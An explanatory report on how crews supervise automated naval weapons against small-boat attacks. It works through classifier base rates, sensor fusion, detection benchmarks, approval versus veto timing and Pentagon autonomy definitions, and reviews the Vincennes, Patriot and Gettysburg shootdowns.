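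Nothing about the classifier has changed. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of all contacts that really are attackers, which has fallen from 20 per cent to a tenth of one per cent. If b is the base rate, d the share of attackers flagged and f the share of harmless boats flagged, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + db]

With this classifier, half of the flagged boats are harmless when 5 per cent of all boats are hostile. If the share of hostile boats is lower, a flagged boat is more likely to be harmless than hostile.

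A captain needs to know how often a flagged boat is an attacker, and nobody can work that out from the classifier's error rates alone. A manufacturer could truthfully call the classifier 95 per cent accurate in both settings, but that figure would be of very little use to a captain, because software that never flagged anything would classify 999 of the 1,000 contacts correctly.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful if the response to it is quick and does no harm. Suppose an operator studies each flagged boat through a camera for half a minute. Checking 51 flags then takes about 25 minutes, which is manageable over a week but impossible in the four minutes of the running example. If each flag led straight to gunfire, most of the boats fired on would not be attackers. It therefore makes sense to use a low threshold for pointing a camera and a much higher one for firing.

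The base rate can also change within seconds. Once one boat has blown up alongside a ship, more attackers are probably on their way, so the next flag is more likely to be true than the last one was. The crew has to judge the current rate from intelligence reports, radio warnings and whatever has just happened. If they wrongly believe they are under attack, they will treat a flag that is 98 per cent likely to be false as though it were 83 per cent likely to be true. Some past misidentifications by warship crews happened in roughly this way.

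### Requiring two sensors to agree

Sensor fusion means combining reports from several sensors into one judgement. The simplest version flags a contact only if two sensors both flag it. Suppose one classifier uses radar and another uses a camera, and each flags 95 per cent of attackers and 5 per cent of harmless boats. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Both flag 90.25 per cent of attackers (0.95 × 0.95) and 0.25 per cent of harmless boats (0.05 × 0.05).

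Flagging only the contacts that both sensors flag cuts average false alarms among the 40 contacts from 1.6 to 0.08, or about one harmless boat in every dozen attacks, while average misses rise from 0.4 to 0.8. This is a very good trade, but a crew more worried about misses can instead flag whatever either sensor flags, which catches 99.75 per cent of attackers but also flags 9.75 per cent of harmless boats. Even the stricter rule is usually wrong when attackers are rare. Among 1,000 contacts with one attacker, it produces an average of about 2.5 false alarms and 0.9 correct flags, so nearly three-quarters of its flags are false.

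This argument is weak because it assumes that the sensors provide independent evidence. Two cameras on one mast face the same glare. Heavy rain degrades ordinary cameras, infrared cameras and radar together. A rough sea hides a low boat behind spray and also fills the radar picture with clutter. The behaviour of a harmless boat can also cause a false alarm on several sensors at once. A teenager who races a jet ski towards a warship for fun will look alarming on both radar and camera, because both sensors correctly detect alarming behaviour.

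A few such cases are enough to undo most of the gain. If one harmless boat in a hundred fools both sensors for the same reason, the joint false-alarm rate is at least 1 per cent, four times the calculated 0.25. Among 1,000 contacts, that means at least ten false alarms instead of two or three. Shared causes also increase misses. If heavy rain hides 3 per cent of attackers from both sensors, no rule for combining the two will catch them, and the detection rate is at most 97 per cent instead of the calculated 99.75.

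False broadcasts are a shared cause on a much larger scale. In GPS spoofing, a transmitter sends counterfeit satellite signals that overpower the real ones, and ships across a whole area then broadcast wrong positions without their crews intending to. Raymaker and colleagues searched the broadcasts of more than 367,000 vessels, from late November 2024 to early February 2025, for movements that no ship could make. They found 31 places where many ships showed such movements together. At least 22 of these show strong evidence of spoofing, including the Strait of Hormuz, more than a year before the war. They inferred the spoofing from ships' tracks and didn't locate any transmitters, but outside reports support 13 of the cases, including Hormuz.

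Spoofing makes harmless ships look suspicious to a crew that checks radar against AIS. If a ferry's broadcast puts it several kilometres from where radar shows it, the radar contact appears to be a vessel that isn't broadcasting. Every other ship in the area is affected at the same time. Many of the places where Raymaker and colleagues found spoofing are near conflicts, where a warship is most likely to rely on this comparison.

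More elaborate fusion methods weight each sensor by its current reliability, which is better than a fixed rule. Liu and colleagues consider this work unfinished, partly because sensors on one ship fail at different moments, leaving the software with contradictory or missing evidence. The software must then identify the faulty sensor, often from the same poor data.

### How well software does in published tests

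Most published tests of ship-detection software use pictures in which people have drawn a box around every vessel. The usual score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 (or from 0 to 1). It combines how many of the vessels the software finds with how many of its boxes are wrong, over the whole range of confidence thresholds. It also depends on how well the boxes fit. If a boat is eight pixels long and the software draws a box of the right size two pixels too far left, the two boxes overlap by 60 per cent of their combined area, and stricter versions of the score count that as a failure. A score of 57 therefore doesn't mean that the software found 57 per cent of the boats.

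Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *WUTDet*, tested 20 detectors on one of the largest collections of this kind, with 100,576 pictures taken from a supply vessel over three months in the waters around Zhoushan, on the Chinese coast. The best detector scored 88.4 on large ships and 56.7 on those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Its overall score was 71.9 in normal conditions, 65.5 in rain and, surprisingly, 72.9 in fog. Presumably the fog also hid distant ships from the people labelling the pictures, so the detector wasn't marked down for missing them.

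The same detector's score fell from 71.8 to 46.3 on a test set that mixed in pictures from two other collections. Some of the mixed set also came from Zhoushan, so the drop on entirely unfamiliar pictures was probably steeper. This drop matters more to a navy than the high scores do, because warships move from one sea to another.

Liang and colleagues label every vessel "ship". They want to avoid collisions, for which the type of vessel hardly matters, and they found that people could not reliably tell the type of the smallest ones. They also removed pictures with no ship in them. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the test therefore gives little evidence of how often the software would report a boat on an empty sea.

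*4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports night-time results from a 2026 competition for infrared detection. The pictures came from German, British and Dutch waters, and the software had to find vessels and navigational objects in 381 of them. The winning entry scored 0.487 on average precision, or 0.827 when the box it drew around an object needed to overlap the true one by only half. The second figure is probably the fairer one for defence, where a boat's rough position is enough at first. Small objects made up 63 per cent of the total and were the main difficulty for every team.

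The winner combined six detectors and needed about 100 seconds per picture, so it would process two in the running example's four minutes. The organisers' simpler detector processed about 32 pictures a second and scored 0.314, or 0.631 on the looser measure. The winning team had also trained its software on the test pictures, without their labels, and a ship in a new strait could not prepare that way.

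Neither test included anyone trying to deceive the software, and neither measured whether it could tell which boats were attackers. Reifschneider's study comes much closer to the problem. It used three detectors trained on a collection that included 261 pictures of unmanned attack craft from public websites and videos. The detectors found undisguised craft 91 to 96 per cent of the time and classified them correctly 84 to 96 per cent of the time. These results are about as good as those of the classifier in the running example, but the pictures were few, and they showed types of craft the software had already learned to recognise.

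A disguise may defeat the camera, so Reifschneider also tested a form of fusion that checks whether a boat moves like the type of vessel identified from the camera image. The harmless traffic came from a week of AIS recordings off the United States in June 2023. The two checks together flagged 4.9 per cent of harmless encounters (37 of 757), but 12.3 per cent of those with pleasure craft (31 of 253). If all 32 harmless boats in the running example were pleasure craft, the higher rate would mean about four false alarms instead of 1.6. False alarms were more common still among boats that came close. One of the checks alone flagged 31 per cent of a few dozen recorded trips that passed near the protected site.

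Software simulated the attacks in this study by replacing the last part of real journeys with invented attack runs. The checks flagged between 93 and 99 per cent of these runs in the main tests and far fewer in some variants. Reifschneider warns against treating these figures as estimates of field performance, because no recordings of real attacks are public. Detection rates are therefore much less certain than false-alarm rates. Anyone can measure false alarms in a working port on an ordinary day, although AIS recordings leave out the many small boats that carry no transponder. Measuring misses requires simulated or staged attacks, and a navy's own trial boats will behave only as its staff expect an enemy to behave.

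Simulations can indicate how much imperfect sensors weaken a defence. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, simulated drones defending a site on land against a swarm of attacking drones. With perfect sensing, the defenders stopped 99.9 per cent of the attackers. When the sensors sometimes missed attackers or misplaced them, the figure fell to 85.6 per cent, so about one in seven attackers was not stopped. The figures would be different for boats at sea. Like Campbell's simulation, this one included only attackers and defenders, so it could not test whether the software would mistakenly shoot down a civilian aircraft.

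## Approval, veto and prior authorisation, and the time each needs

In the running example, the classifier flags about nine of the 40 contacts, and one or two of the nine are harmless. A person who checks each flagged boat before a weapon fires could catch most of those mistakes. But the attackers cover about 20 metres a second during each check, so the timing of the person's decision and what the weapons do in the meantime matter a great deal.

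### Who decides, and when

Under approval, no weapon fires at a contact until a person says yes. In the strictest version, the person approves each engagement separately. A person can also approve a group, such as eight boats approaching together, and let the weapons engage them in any order. That approval covers only those eight, so a ninth boat that arrives later needs its own.

Under veto, the system chooses a contact and fires unless a person stops it in time.

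Under prior authorisation, a person switches on automatic engagement for a set area, period and kind of target, for instance unmanned boats that come within 3 kilometres during the next ten minutes. The person decides before knowing which boats will come, or whether any will.

Approval and veto have opposite results when the supervisor does nothing. If a distracted or overwhelmed supervisor fails to respond, a system that needs approval will not fire and an attacker may get through, while a system subject to veto will fire, perhaps at a fishing boat. A navy choosing between them is also choosing which mistake it would rather risk when the supervisor runs out of time.

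One ship can use several of these forms of supervision at once. Prior authorisation, for example, usually comes with a veto, because somebody on board can normally switch the weapon off.

### The Pentagon's three categories

The US Defense Department's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once active, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one that lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

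Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that a person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target and then activates the weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon finds its own target after a person activates it.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about a "loop" of decisions. With a person "in the loop", the system completes a step and waits for the person to act before it continues. With a person "on the loop", the system can complete every step alone while the person watches and can abort.

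| Form of supervision | Pentagon category | Usual phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each engagement | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
| Approval of a group | Semi-autonomous, if the group is specific enough | In the loop for the group, but not for each boat |
| Veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop |
| Prior authorisation | Autonomous; also operator-supervised if operators can still stop it | On the loop if someone is watching, otherwise neither |

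This match is only approximate, partly because a weapon's design doesn't determine how people use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final call on each target, so the drone is semi-autonomous in use although it is operator-supervised by design.

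Approving a group of targets causes a different difficulty, because the group can scatter. The Department counts "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as a specific group, but not a general class or type of target. An officer who approves "those eight boats" is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who approves "any boat of that type" is using an autonomous one. An article in Just Security raises the question of what happens if a tank formation has scattered by the time a swarm of drones arrives. At 40 knots, boats can be 2.5 kilometres from where the officer saw them within two minutes, with fishing boats all around. If the ship has tracked every boat without a break, they are still the eight that the officer approved. If it has lost some of them, software has to work out which boats belonged to the group, and it is then selecting targets itself.

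The Department also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, identify and rank possible targets before a person gets involved, as long as an operator decides which ones to engage. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that does this as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told the Department to update the directive within 90 days. The Department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

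### How crews supervise Phalanx and Aegis

The Phalanx gun can fire automatically, or it can recommend firing and wait for an operator's approval. In automatic mode, the crew can veto firing only while somebody is watching and can reach the stop control, and against a missile they have only a few seconds to do so.

The current American version also has an infrared camera, which navies wanted for defence against small boats. The camera matters as much for supervision as for aiming, because it lets an operator see the target, and an operator with only a radar track has little basis for a veto.

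An Aegis crew supervises a whole battle rather than one gun. The U.S. Navy's public fact file, *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), describes the system as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. According to Work, Aegis's automatic mode is for air or missile raids so large they would overwhelm human operators. The crew can quickly take back control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original directive in 2012, describes several Aegis modes with different degrees of autonomy.

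A captain who orders the fully automatic mode gives something close to prior authorisation, and can still veto by taking the system out of that mode.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that Aegis and similar older systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output. An officer who switches on automatic fire in such a system can therefore predict fairly well what it will do. Software that has learned from examples is harder to predict, especially in waters unlike those in its training images. This matters more for prior authorisation than for approval, because an officer who authorises fire in advance can rely only on a prediction.

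### What review costs in the running example

Suppose that one person needs 20 seconds to examine a contact and decide, after which a weapon needs its usual 15 seconds. The person starts on the next contact while the weapon is firing. The number of engagements that fit into the time available is then

approved engagements = (time available − time per engagement) ÷ review time

rounded down. With 243 seconds, this gives 228 ÷ 20, or 11 engagements, compared with 32 for the two weapons alone. The person is now the bottleneck. One of the two weapons has nothing to do, because the other is always free again before the next approval comes.

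Examining eleven contacts is enough to cover the eight attackers, which the ship could deal with in 175 seconds, but only if the person picks the right boats. Examining all 40 contacts would take more than 13 minutes, and 11 picked at random would include only about two of the attackers.

The classifier makes approval workable because it flags an average of 9.2 contacts, which take only 184 seconds to review. Nobody looks at the other 31 or so, and an attacker among them gets through even if the person reviewing makes no mistakes.

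If each new shot needs a fresh review and half the shots fail, 11 engagements stop only five or six boats on average. It makes more sense for an approval to last until the weapons have stopped the boat, because the idle weapon can then take the repeat shots.

Under veto, the weapons fire without waiting for approval. Each takes 15 seconds per target, so together they start on a new target every 7.5 seconds on average. The person still needs 20 seconds to examine each target, and can therefore examine only about three in eight before a weapon fires. The classifier flags an average of 1.6 harmless boats. A reviewer who never makes a mistake would save all of them under approval, but only 0.6 under veto, so the weapons would hit one.

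However, the weapons don't have to fire as fast as they can. If the system spread nine engagements over the four minutes, they would begin about 25 seconds apart, and the person could examine each target before the system engaged it. Veto would then protect fishing boats about as well as approval, provided the person was paying attention. But the ship would have less time to repeat failed shots, and the last attackers would come much closer before a weapon engaged them. With 20 attackers, there would be no time for such pauses.

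### More reviewers, groups and earlier warning

Under approval, a second reviewer raises the number of engagements from 11 to 22 if the two divide the contacts between them. A third adds only six, because the weapons then limit the number. If the captain wants both reviewers to agree on every boat, the number stays at 11 at best. Requiring agreement makes mistakes rarer, but two people looking at the same blurred picture are likely to make some of the same ones.

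| Crew notices the craft at | Weapons alone | Approval, one reviewer | Approval, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 km | 44 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 km | 32 | 11 | 22 |
| 4 km | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 km | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 km | 6 | 1 | 2 |

These figures assume that every shot works. One reviewer can no longer keep up with eight boats at 4 kilometres, and two reviewers can barely keep up at 3 kilometres. Approving each engagement is not feasible at 2 kilometres, though the weapons would fail to stop all eight boats at that distance even without the approval step.

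Each extra kilometre of warning adds 49 seconds, enough for two or three more reviews. The real gain is smaller, because a distant boat is harder to judge. In the earlier camera example, a boat like the Magura V5 was four pixels long at 5 kilometres. A reviewer might study it for well over 20 seconds and still not know what it was.

Group approval saves more time. If the person needs 40 seconds to examine the eight boats together, the two weapons can finish engaging them 60 seconds later. The total is then 100 seconds instead of 175, which leaves plenty of time for repeat shots.

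But one approval now covers eight boats, any of which may have been wrongly flagged. If the crew relied on the classifier alone, with 17 per cent of its flags wrong and the errors independent, a group of eight flagged boats would contain no harmless ones only 22 per cent of the time. The real figure should be better, because keeping formation and turning together is further evidence that the boats are attacking. The person who approves a group therefore has to check that every boat in it is behaving like the others. A fishing boat heading the same way is easy to overlook in a quick glance at eight symbols.

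### How many tasks one supervisor can handle

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Cummings and Mitchell define it as monitoring a complex system and stepping in from time to time through an automated agent. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), they argue that predictions of how many drones one person can control must include the time the drones spend waiting for that person. Long waits could make the whole system fail.

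Boats keep moving while they wait for review. If a person examines the eight attackers one at a time, the last one waits 140 seconds, by which time it has travelled 2.9 kilometres and is about 3 kilometres from the ship. Reviewing the nearest boats first reduces the danger, but someone or something has to keep re-sorting the queue.

In one simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. Their performance and their grasp of the situation both fell sharply with 16 missiles. The researchers suggested that performance suffers once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. In the running example, eight reviews would keep the reviewer busy for 66 per cent of the four minutes and 11 reviews for 91 per cent, so by this rule one reviewer can do eight well but cannot be relied on to do 11.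 The rule comes from a different task, and nobody has published a similar figure for sorting small boats.

In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person supervised a much larger number, a swarm of more than 100 robots of different kinds. ZME Science reports that the supervisor coped overall but was briefly overloaded at times. According to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, 95 per cent of workload estimates were in the normal range, and the longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

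That result is encouraging for a long mission, but for a ship under attack, an overload of 215 seconds would take up nearly nine-tenths of the 243 seconds available. The supervisor's workload in the worst four minutes is what matters, and an average over a whole shift conceals it. The robots were also on the supervisor's own side, and most could keep working unattended, whereas someone must judge what each unknown boat near a warship is and what its operators intend.

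Operators of the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone, struggled with simultaneous errors and missed some of them when researchers gave them more than one drone to manage. The number of vehicles that one person can supervise evidently depends mostly on how often they must make a decision, and a mass attack requires many decisions at once.

### What makes a veto real

A stop button lets the operator veto an engagement only if there is enough time to use it between the operator learning which boat the system has chosen and the system firing. If the screen shows the target only as the gun opens fire, the operator can prevent the second burst but not the first.

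The operator also needs information that doesn't come from the classifier, such as a camera picture, a radio reply or a report from a helicopter. Without it, the operator can only accept the classification or guess.

The stop control should work on one engagement at a time, which makes it much easier to use than one that shuts down the whole defence. If an operator doubted one boat out of nine, shutting everything down would spare a possible fishing boat but let the other eight keep approaching, so most operators would probably not do it.

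Finally, the operator needs the authority to act without asking the captain. If asking takes ten seconds, each review takes 30 seconds instead of 20. With the weapons firing at full speed, the operator can then examine only one in four targets before they are engaged, instead of three in eight. An operator who expects to be punished for a mistaken stop will also hesitate, which lengthens the review in the same way.

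The Department of Defense's directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, that show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, and that include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It sets no minimum time for a decision.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that on-the-loop supervision collapses into rubber-stamping in realistic conditions because of short decision times, the speed of machines and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence. The arithmetic supports this for a large attack or a fast missile, but not for nine flagged boats spread over four minutes, when the operator has time to look properly at each. Arithmetic can't show whether operators actually do so.

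### A design that waits for authorisation

Engineers can also build the requirement for permission into the software. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes such a design for groups of aerial and ground drones and illustrates it with a coastal surveillance example. Each sensor report becomes a token, a small data record with a source, a time, a confidence level and an expiry time. A mission can start only when the system has enough unexpired evidence and an authorisation token from a supervisor.

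The expiry times are a good idea for naval defence too. Two believable reports can be misleading when combined if one is a minute old and the boat has since turned away. An approval could also expire, so that permission to fire on a boat lapses once tracking is lost or the boat changes course.

But the "supervisor" in this design need not be a person. Borghoff and colleagues use the word for a software component that enforces policies, and the authorisation it issues can represent either human or policy oversight. A navy that adopted the design could satisfy the authorisation step with a written rule, which would turn approval into prior authorisation.

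The design also includes a hardware veto, a circuit board between each drone's controller and motors that can limit or block a dangerous command even if an intruder has taken over the software. The board responds to conditions such as too much thrust, too steep a tilt or a nearby obstacle. It can keep a drone from crashing, but it can't recognise a fishing boat, so someone still has to decide whether the drone has the right target.

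### Three hard cases

If an operator approves every contact within a second, the weapon still formally counts as semi-autonomous, with a person in the loop approving each engagement. In the running example, the ship could complete all 32 engagements this way, presumably because the operator is not reviewing them. A quick approval can be genuine, though, if the operator has already watched the boat for three minutes and only the final press takes a second. How often the operator refuses is therefore a better test than speed. If 17 per cent of flags are wrong, 20 flags in a row will all be right only about 2 per cent of the time, so an operator who has approved 20 in a row was probably not checking.

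Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. The exclusion might well cover a ship under attack. If the rule did apply, a five-second review would still allow 30 of the 32 engagements in the example. The rule would therefore guard against reflexive button-pressing while preventing few engagements, but five seconds is only a quarter of the time the reviewer needs to examine a boat.

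Under prior authorisation, an officer sets the area and the kind of target in advance, and may have turned to other work by the time the weapon fires. The weapon is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, and operator-supervised only if its operators can still stop it. The risk of error grows with the length of the authorisation. If 12 harmless boats enter the area each hour and the classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, the chance of at least one wrong flag is about 10 per cent over ten minutes and 46 per cent over an hour. Over a full day, the classifier would wrongly flag 14 boats on average, and if nobody is watching, each wrong flag could lead to gunfire. The same authorisation, with the same software, can therefore be reasonable for ten minutes but reckless for a day.

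Two older American weapons show how much it matters to limit a weapon's targets, search area and mission length. Work describes CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that listened only for submarines and ignored ships on the surface. The risk of a mistaken attack was very low, since there was no civilian traffic at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. LOCAAS, a flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared that mistakes would become too likely as the search area grew or the mission went on longer. A busy strait is much more like the LOCAAS case than the CAPTOR one.

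Work would accept a good deal of prior authorisation. He holds that a person exercises enough judgement if the weapon chooses its target as part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to attack. He argues that requiring a person at every step would be absurd for a weapon that releases 40 small munitions over a target group, because it would need 40 operators for a few seconds' work. This is a strong argument for group approval, where a person has already identified the group, but a weaker one for what the officer did in this case, which was to approve an area before the boats were there. Work also expects the person to know the setting, including whether civilians are present, and in a strait that knowledge goes out of date within minutes.

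Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College Press, argues that the Pentagon should define human judgement over the whole engagement process instead of fixating on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. For this officer, that means asking what they knew about the traffic, how they chose the limits and when they planned to check again. These are fair questions, but good answers don't remove the need for a stop control, because even a careful officer can't foresee that a ferry will break down inside the area.

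If an operator loses the data link to a weapon, sailors nearby can still shut down a gun on the ship's own deck, but there may be no one near a gun on an unmanned guard boat. Scharre notes that the 2023 directive dropped the earlier policy's requirement that some supervised weapons have people close enough to switch them off by hand.

The operator can veto an attack only while the link works. If the link fails and the weapon keeps choosing targets, it is operating under prior authorisation, whether or not anyone intended that. The Department of Defense has no separate rule for this situation, but its definition of an operator-supervised system requires that operators be able to intervene even when the system fails, and it counts degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that keeps selecting new targets after it has lost contact with its operator fits that definition poorly.

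The weapon could instead cease fire when the link drops, just as some of the drones in the design by Borghoff and colleagues would land or shut down if they lost their radio signal. That protects fishing boats, but it removes part of the ship's defence when jamming may mean that an attack has begun. A compromise is to let the weapon finish the engagements that a person has already approved and start no others. With two guns and eight approved boats, that would take about a minute if every shot worked. The weapon should do more than this only if a commander has decided in advance that it may carry on alone, and has set the area, the period and the kind of target.

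## How well people have supervised automated defences

Approval and veto protect a fishing boat only if the supervisor notices when the machine is wrong. The best evidence on whether supervisors notice comes from a few accidents that armed forces investigated in detail. Experiments provide some further evidence, though many of their participants had no experience of the work.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

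On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting crewed Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Thirteen of them had gathered near merchant ships, and one group had fired at the cruiser's helicopter. Four minutes after the Vincennes opened fire on the boats, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

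The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered with the data the ship's Aegis system had recorded. Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly throughout.

| | What the crew reported | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at firing | 7,800 feet and descending | Nearly 13,000 feet and climbing |
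| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Identification signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code that civilian aircraft also use |
| Route | Veering off to attack | Inside its air corridor, about 3 miles from the centre line |

The crew probably labelled the airliner an F-14 because of a mistake with the identification equipment. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the equipment kept picking up signals from around the airport for almost 90 seconds. The operator had to move the area it covered by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there may well have replied. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put the label on the large screen. Several people also thought they had heard the ship's intelligence section report an F-14, but the section denied making the report.

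The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain, because the sailor who kept making them had a console that showed the altitude rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Fogarty's team also thought the sailor might have confused altitude with distance, which was falling. One crew member misremembered the altitude as 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through only 33 seconds after the missile had hit it.

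Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about 220 seconds after he learned of the contact, nearly as long as the 243 seconds in the running example. For most of that time he was watching the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The large screen in front of Rogers could not show altitude, so he relied on what his air defence adviser told him. The adviser could have checked the altitude on his own console but did not, because he trusted the people reporting it.

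Rogers was not reckless, since he had announced that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but then held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. When an officer said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The aircraft answered none of the ship's warnings, which seemed to confirm the threat. But the ship had sent several of them on a military frequency, some addressed to an "Iranian fighter", and an airline pilot would have had little reason to respond to those.

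Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. He also thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude reports had mattered. General George Crist, head of CENTCOM, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He thought the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label, and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

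If Crowe was right, the more serious error came before the flight took off. The American force's standing instructions classed every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy, in a region with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. An airliner from Iran was therefore presumed hostile until shown otherwise. Crist ordered the instructions corrected.

The crew's false picture also reached the public. Crowe's first statement said the aircraft was flying fast, diving, and outside its usual corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

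The Vincennes had enough missiles and enough time to look at the contact again, but the boats were taking up most of the captain's attention. The capacity formula does not account for this distraction. Boats that do a ship little damage can still make its crew more likely to shoot down a harmless aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Vincennes crew misread mostly correct data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a land-based air and missile defence system, trusted incorrect classifications.

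In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning from a mission, killing its crew of two. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. Their system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like theirs. In a second case, Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the shootdown killed its pilot.

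CENTCOM blamed the Tornado's faulty identification transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and fired in what they believed was self-defence, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found wider problems. The electronic identification of friendly aircraft had worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Battery crews often knew little about what other units could see. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

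That training suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a classifier that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real ones. The Patriots probably stopped all nine missiles, so the system was good at its main task. An operator who always agreed with the system would usually have been right, but would also have approved both fatal mistakes.

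A person could have prevented at least some of these incidents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that in some of them Patriot was in a mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and the person confirmed it. In those cases, even approval, the strictest form of supervision, did not prevent the engagement.

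CSET attributes the crews' trust in Patriot partly to drills that rewarded quick reactions over judgement, and partly to the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. The system did not fully deserve that reputation. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flawed software development contributes to military accidents, describes how a Patriot computer in 1991 tracked missiles less precisely because it had been running so long. Specialists had written a correction, but they did not expect crews to leave the computer on that long and did not treat the update as urgent.

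*Machine Failing* uses this case, the Vincennes and the 2003 shootdowns to argue that such accidents come largely from poor contact between the people who write the software and the people who use it. The argument has a lot of merit, because even a very sceptical supervisor can't catch an error if the screen doesn't show the evidence for it. The Vincennes's main screen didn't show altitude, and its identification equipment didn't follow its target. The Defense Science Board wanted changes to Patriot's software and displays, along with more operator control.

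### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Both kinds of failure occurred together in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, and nobody died. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute and targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

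The Gettysburg's crew believed they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis had just fired missiles and drones at the carrier group, sooner than the crew had expected. The cruiser's identification equipment had been failing on and off, and the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. The data link that should have shown the positions of friendly aircraft had also deteriorated. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble.

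Even so, investigators found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, according to TWZ. Other people called for the ship to cease fire, but the crew did not hear or did not heed them.

The captain decided to fire, and the investigators were much harder on him than Fogarty had been on Rogers. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that they called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping quiet about their doubts and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake) and too little training with the rest of the group. The Gettysburg had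 spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier.

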